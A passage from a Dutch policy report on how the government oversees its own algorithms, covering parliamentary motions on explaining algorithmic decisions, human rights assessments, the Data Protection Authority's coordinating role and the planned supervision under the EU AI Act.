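The institute considered a compulsory assessment only a first step. In February 2023 it advised the Tweede Kamer to ask how the cabinet would publish the assessments, since members cannot debate an agency's difficult choices without seeing them. It also wanted the cabinet to monitor whether assessments cover three points that agencies in the 2022 study had not always weighed: the cost of safeguards, alternatives such as the zero option, and the system's effectiveness. It said agencies should state which fairness measure they use and repeat the assessment periodically, because some effects only become visible later.

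Van Huffelen wrote to the Senate eight days after this message. She supported a compulsory assessment but did not know exactly how many agencies carried one out. She was still considering whether to publish all the results or give them only to supervisors, in which case the register would at least show the public that an assessment had taken place. Giving the results only to supervisors would protect fraud detection methods but leave members of parliament unable to judge the agency's reasoning.

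In the same letter, she mentioned partial publication, which could solve much of this problem. An agency can disclose what its safeguards cost, which alternatives it considered and how well the system performs without revealing how it selects suspects.

### From motions to research plans

In the Senate debate of 21 March 2023, the GroenLinks senator Veldhoen called for a duty like the French one. Every decision based on an algorithm would have to mention the algorithm or be invalid. The duty would also apply when an official made the decision but looked at the person only because an algorithm had marked them as a risk. She compared invalidating such decisions to the treatment of unlawfully obtained evidence in a criminal trial.

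Veldhoen argued that such a law would have exposed discriminatory algorithms in the childcare benefits scandal and SyRI much earlier. This is plausible for the benefits model if the explanation had listed the model's indicators. Disclosing only that the tax office used an algorithm would not have revealed that nationality was one of them. SyRI is a weaker example, because the court stopped it on privacy grounds.

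During the debate the government promised that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of their AI. A week later the Senate adopted five motions (Eerste Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, 2023). In one, Veldhoen asked the government to study a new way of making laws that agencies will carry out with algorithms. Another, from senator Verkerk, concerned legislation to improve democratic control. The others dealt with expertise among the Senate's staff, digital literacy in teacher training, and the values and conduct that a democracy under the rule of law needs. The sponsors held over two more motions, on a digital affairs committee and on automated decisions with a high impact on human rights.

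The Tweede Kamer had meanwhile adopted a motion by its member Van Baarle, asking how the duty to give reasons could change so that every decision states whether it rests on an algorithm or risk profiling. The ministries' 2024 discussion paper was partly a response. The ministries did not yet consider the subject clear enough to decide whether to legislate, and put their questions to the public.

Junior minister Van Marum summarised the 16 responses in a letter to parliament of 11 July 2025. Many respondents wanted more openness about the role of algorithms in individual decisions. A group of academics proposed an amendment requiring authorities to explain in plain language which data and decision rules they had used. The association of municipalities asked for clear limits instead of open standards that each authority has to interpret for itself.

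Van Marum wrote that more was needed and that the cabinet would examine whether to amend the General Administrative Law Act. He announced meetings on the legal questions, and separate work on what citizens need to know and which methods already work. A bill to change the duty to give reasons was already in preparation, but he left the algorithm proposals out of it because the bill was not specifically about algorithms. A Dutch duty to explain would therefore need another bill.

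The Senate's request moved even more slowly. In a letter of 18 December 2025, Van Marum reported that he had not yet commissioned the study that Veldhoen's motion had requested more than two and a half years earlier. The suitable research organisations had no capacity. He promised an update by March 2026.

The promise to publish assessments had also weakened in practice. Van Marum wrote that public bodies were themselves responsible for assessing how their algorithms affected fundamental rights. His ministry recommended that they use the IAMA and encouraged them to publish the results in the register. It was exploring whether to make assessments more binding for specific types of algorithm, and he promised the Senate an answer before the end of 2026.

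Van Marum also said that from 3 August 2026 the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, would require users of new high-risk AI systems to assess the consequences for fundamental rights. But the ministries had acknowledged in 2024 that the regulation would not cover relatively simple rule-based systems. European rules would therefore not require an agency to assess a rule-based profile like DUO's before introducing it.

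## How the Data Protection Authority became algorithm supervisor

Rules about algorithms have little effect unless someone checks whether agencies follow them. In the Netherlands, several kinds of body do this, and they have different powers to deal with faults.

| Kind of supervision | Who does it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checks | Data protection officers, ethics committees | Advise and warn the agency they work for |
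| Audit | The Court of Audit; the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's own audit service | Test an algorithm against criteria and report the result |
| Coordination | The AP's algorithm department, since 2023 | Collect signs of risk, bring supervisors together, explain the rules |
| Enforcement | The AP under data protection law; other supervisors in their own fields | Intervene; the AP can warn, halt the processing of data or impose a fine |

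Data protection officers can step in before a system affects anyone, but they depend on colleagues to act on their advice, as UWV's officer found with the warnings about cookies. Ethics committees have the same weakness if they can only advise. A committee with a veto would be harder to ignore, but the agency's board would have to answer for decisions it had not made, and staff might start leaving ethical questions to the committee.

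Auditors need criteria to test a system against. In 2022 the Auditdienst Rijk found that central government often developed algorithms without first setting clear criteria and mostly had no checks in place afterwards. Junior minister Van Huffelen reported these findings to the Tweede Kamer that December.

### The institute's criticism

In its March 2021 note for the Senate, the Rathenau Instituut acknowledged that supervisors such as the Data Protection Authority (AP) and the Court of Audit had ways to check whether government used algorithms responsibly. But it doubted how much this meant in practice, and asked whether supervision sometimes existed only on paper (a "papieren werkelijkheid"). It wrote that supervisors had too often failed to detect badly working automated decisions in time and raise the alarm. It suggested that senators discuss whether the supervisors were equipped for the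 job.

The note did not list the failures, but cases in this field support its criticism. A court, not a supervisor, ended SyRI. DUO kept its risk profile for students for about eleven years. The criticism also applies to the AP, which began investigating the childcare benefits model after a tip in 2017, when the tax office had been using it for four years.

The institute's 2022 advice included a stronger position for data protection officers and the option of tightening law and supervision. Turning guidelines into legal obligations would let a supervisor penalise agencies that ignore them, which it cannot do while they are only guidelines.

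### From no new supervisor to the AP

The government had long thought it did not need a separate algorithm supervisor. In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners studied the question for the interior ministry and found no legal gaps in supervisors' powers over government algorithms. It reasoned that agencies use algorithms to carry out their tasks, so whoever supervises a task can also supervise the algorithm used for it. It advised against a separate supervisor for the time being, but wanted the government to keep reviewing the matter. The Rathenau Instituut concluded from the cabinet's letters in the following period that the cabinet considered the law and supervision largely in order, with some gaps still to close.

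This view is compatible with the institute's criticism. A supervisor with all the legal powers it needs can still miss a faulty system because it lacks staff or technical knowledge, or does not know the system exists.

In June 2021 the cabinet presented a policy agenda on rules and supervision for algorithms, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2021). It still saw no legal gaps in principle, but acknowledged some fragmentation in practice. The agenda contained eight actions, including:

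- a legal basis for using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by algorithms
- a proposal for further legal safeguards, possibly including duties to inform the public and explain how algorithms work
- a trial with a tool for openness, such as an algorithm register
- one consistent framework for supervising government algorithms, and a new evaluation of supervision in 2022

Most of the existing guidance was voluntary. The cabinet's overview listed 15 rules, guidelines and tools, some still in development, and marked only the data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing as compulsory. Progress on the legal actions was slow. Almost a year and a half later, the institute was still describing the use of sensitive data for bias tests as something lawmakers could allow.

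The agenda did not propose a new supervisor, but it included a plan to ask the institute how agencies could put human rights safeguards into practice. The institute later studied this question in *Algoritmes afwegen*.

Six months later the government's position changed. The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 announced that algorithms would be checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and that an algorithm supervisor would oversee this. The budget annex assigned the money to the AP. The interior ministry only started exploring what the supervisor should do in the spring of 2022, after the coalition had chosen the organisation.

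The institute does not appear to have taken a public position on the choice of the AP, and there is no sign that it brought about that choice. In its 2021 note, it criticised existing supervision but did not propose a new supervisor, and *Algoritmes afwegen* came out after the coalition agreement. Van Huffelen's letter on setting up the supervisor refers to several other advisory reports but not to the institute. *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht* (Nas and Ouburg, 2022), written for the interior ministry by the consultancy Privacy Company, calls the decision a direct result of the uproar over the childcare benefits scandal, which had led to many motions in parliament.

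### A coordinator with a small budget

In November 2022 the ministry discussed possible tasks with supervisors, officials, academics, companies and civil society organisations. Many experts said no single supervisor could oversee all algorithms and AI. Almost every supervisor will encounter AI in its own sector and needs to know that sector to judge the risks. Nas and Ouburg counted at least 22 existing supervisors. The experts preferred a body that would help these supervisors work together. They saw little use in a new complaints desk, partly because there are already so many that another could confuse citizens.

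Van Huffelen largely followed this advice. In her letter to the Tweede Kamer of 22 December 2022, she gave the AP three tasks from January 2023: identifying risks that cut across sectors, improving cooperation between supervisors, and working with them on a shared explanation of the rules. The AP placed the work in a new department, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes.

The budget was €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024 and €3 million in 2025, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. Nas and Ouburg estimated that €1 million would pay for about 6.5 full-time staff. At that rate, €3.6 million would pay for about 23, but this is a rough calculation at 2022 prices, not a count of actual staff. They expected no visibly better supervision in the first year, because the money would mainly go to knowledge and cooperation. The lead author knew the organisation, having worked at the AP for 12 years.

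The AP also received €2.61 million a year from 2023 to strengthen its supervision of algorithms under data protection law. This work is separate from its coordination role, and the AP has much stronger powers to carry it out. It can issue warnings, halt data processing and impose fines, as it had done to the tax office over the benefits model and the blacklist. But it can use these powers only where an algorithm involves personal data.

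The coordination role gave the AP no new enforcement powers. Van Huffelen promised to explore them in 2023 and named several possibilities. The AP could investigate whether agencies had carried out human rights assessments, check whether they had filled in the algorithm register, or monitor compliance with the government's framework for using algorithms. The first two would require legal duties that did not exist. Without them, the AP could point out that an agency had skipped an assessment or left a system out of the register, but could not penalise it for that alone.

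### Arguments for and against the AP

The AP had experience from investigating one of the best-known cases of discrimination by a government algorithm. It also had the power to act when a risky system used personal data, as systems that profile citizens do. A new body would have had to build expertise and wait for a law to give it powers.

The AP's independence was another advantage, since ministries and their agencies use many of the algorithms in question. But that independence is limited in its coordination role. Under the 2022 arrangement, the interior ministry commissions the work and agrees the activities with the AP, while the justice ministry funds the work. The interior ministry therefore helps decide what the coordinator examines, even though its own policies may be part of the problem.

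Member of parliament Renske Leijten thought that the AP had not become an algorithm supervisor. In *Motie van het lid Leijten*, Leijten (2023) called it an "expertisecentrum" and pointed out that Van Huffelen herself wanted to manage expectations because of the limited budget. Leijten wanted real supervision of how government algorithms work and what they contain.

Van Huffelen's December 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer offers a partial answer to Leijten's description of the new department. She stressed that algorithms were subject to the law and that the AP already had broad enforcement powers, which it had used in response to DUO's fraud checks. But the AP had those powers before 2023 and would have had them without the new role. Her answer shows that the AP could supervise algorithms, but Leijten's description still largely holds.

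Overlap with other supervisors is another concern. The consumer and markets authority ACM can act when algorithms mislead consumers, and the digital infrastructure authority RDI supervises algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and safe. Van Huffelen addressed this by leaving all existing powers where they were. This prevents supervisors from fighting over powers, but it also means the AP can't order another supervisor to investigate a risk it has found.

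The AP found discrimination in both the childcare benefits model and DUO's profile, which is fairly reassuring for anyone worried that a privacy authority will focus on privacy and miss other harms. It could make these findings because both systems processed personal data. Data protection law gives the AP less basis for objecting when an agency handles data lawfully but uses an algorithm that is unfair or does not work.

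### What the AP has done in the role

The work began slowly. During the start-up phase, Computable reported that AP chair Aleid Wolfsen could not yet predict when companies or public bodies might receive the first reprimands. The AP still had to write down the requirements for algorithms that process personal data.

In July 2023 the department published the first of its regular reports on algorithm risks. In it, the AP recommended making registration compulsory for public bodies' high-risk algorithms, which the cabinet had already promised to do. The department also surveyed other supervisors and helped add algorithms and AI to the platform on which digital supervisors cooperate. In May 2023, 36 experts advised the department to keep to its existing tasks, partly because its budget was small and those tasks were already ambitious.

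The third report, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has a chapter on the risks of profiling systems and on random sampling, which the Rathenau Instituut had presented to parliament in 2022 as an alternative to profiling. The AP's role as algorithm supervisor originated in a government scandal but now also covers much of the private sector. The sixth report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (February 2026), focuses on recruitment. The AP found that both employers and applicants were using AI much more, for purposes ranging from writing job advertisements to video interviews with virtual recruiters.

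PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports on research for the AP in which nearly two in five respondents did not know that they have a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a consequential decision about them. In October, after examining a sample of debt collection agencies, the AP warned that their use of AI could lead to wrong decisions and discrimination, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). The agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to look for information about debtors, including their social media activity.

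Such studies can reveal a problem before anyone complains, which the institute had found missing in 2021, but they do not show whether supervisors now catch faulty systems sooner. In the known government cases, journalists, the courts and the AP, in its older role as privacy supervisor, pressed for change.

### Supervision under the AI Act

The AI Act requires each member state to appoint authorities to supervise compliance with most of its rules, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The cabinet asked the AP's algorithm department and the RDI to advise on the Dutch arrangement in consultation with the other supervisors, and adopted most of their advice. Junior minister Aerdts presented the plan, which names ten authorities, on 20 April 2026 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026).

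| Field | Proposed authority |
|---|---|
| Banned AI practices | AP; the financial markets authority AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions |
| Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes | AP |
| High-risk uses in areas such as education, biometrics and public services | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate ILT |
| Financial services by financial institutions | AFM and the central bank DNB |
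| The courts' own AI systems | The procurator general at the Supreme Court; the president of the Council of State's judicial division |
| Products such as toys, machines and medical devices | The existing product supervisors: the RDI, the ILT and three other inspectorates |

The RDI would be the central contact point and coordinate the system with the AP. The cabinet gave the AP the areas that had no obvious supervisor, because it wanted to avoid further fragmentation and considered the AP experienced in working across sectors. The AP had an interest in this outcome, since it helped write the advice. Still, the alternative was to extend the mandates of several other supervisors, each of which would have had to build its own AI expertise.

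The plan also addresses the worry that the AP would focus too narrowly on privacy. Supervision under the AI Act would be independent of the AP's data protection work and have equal standing. One board member would be responsible for it, and the AP could not make decisions in this field without that member's consent. This prevents AI supervision from being absorbed into data protection, although the two parts of the AP may then reach different conclusions about the same system.

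The authorities receive their formal task and powers under the AI Act only when a Dutch implementing law takes effect. In April the cabinet opened a six-week public consultation on a draft. It still had to obtain the Council of State's advice and find all the necessary funding before it could send the bill to parliament. It accepted that the law would probably miss the AI Act's deadline. The European rules apply in the meantime, so banned practices have been illegal since February 2025, even though no Dutch authority can yet punish them under the AI Act. If a practice involves personal data, the AP may still be able to act under data protection law.

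Funding is also uncertain. Aerdts wrote that the new tasks might require extra funds or a shift of existing ones. In September the government announced a 2027 budget of €56.8 million for the AP, which is €3.1 million, or about 5%, less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). If the AP has to pay for its AI tasks out of this budget, it will have less for other work, including the data protection investigations that have so far given it influence over government algorithms.

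The Commission began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, when new transparency duties also took effect (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*). Van Marum had told the Senate that users of new high-risk systems would also have to assess the consequences for fundamental rights from that month. But in December 2025 the cabinet informed the Tweede Kamer that the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The assessment now becomes compulsory in December 2027, and the AP has urged organisations to start preparing (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

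The later date does not affect simple rule-based profiles like DUO's, which remain outside the AI Act. According to Conventus Law, the Dutch draft law adds no requirements beyond the European ones. The AP would therefore still have to rely on data protection law to act against such a profile, as it did before it became algorithm supervisor.
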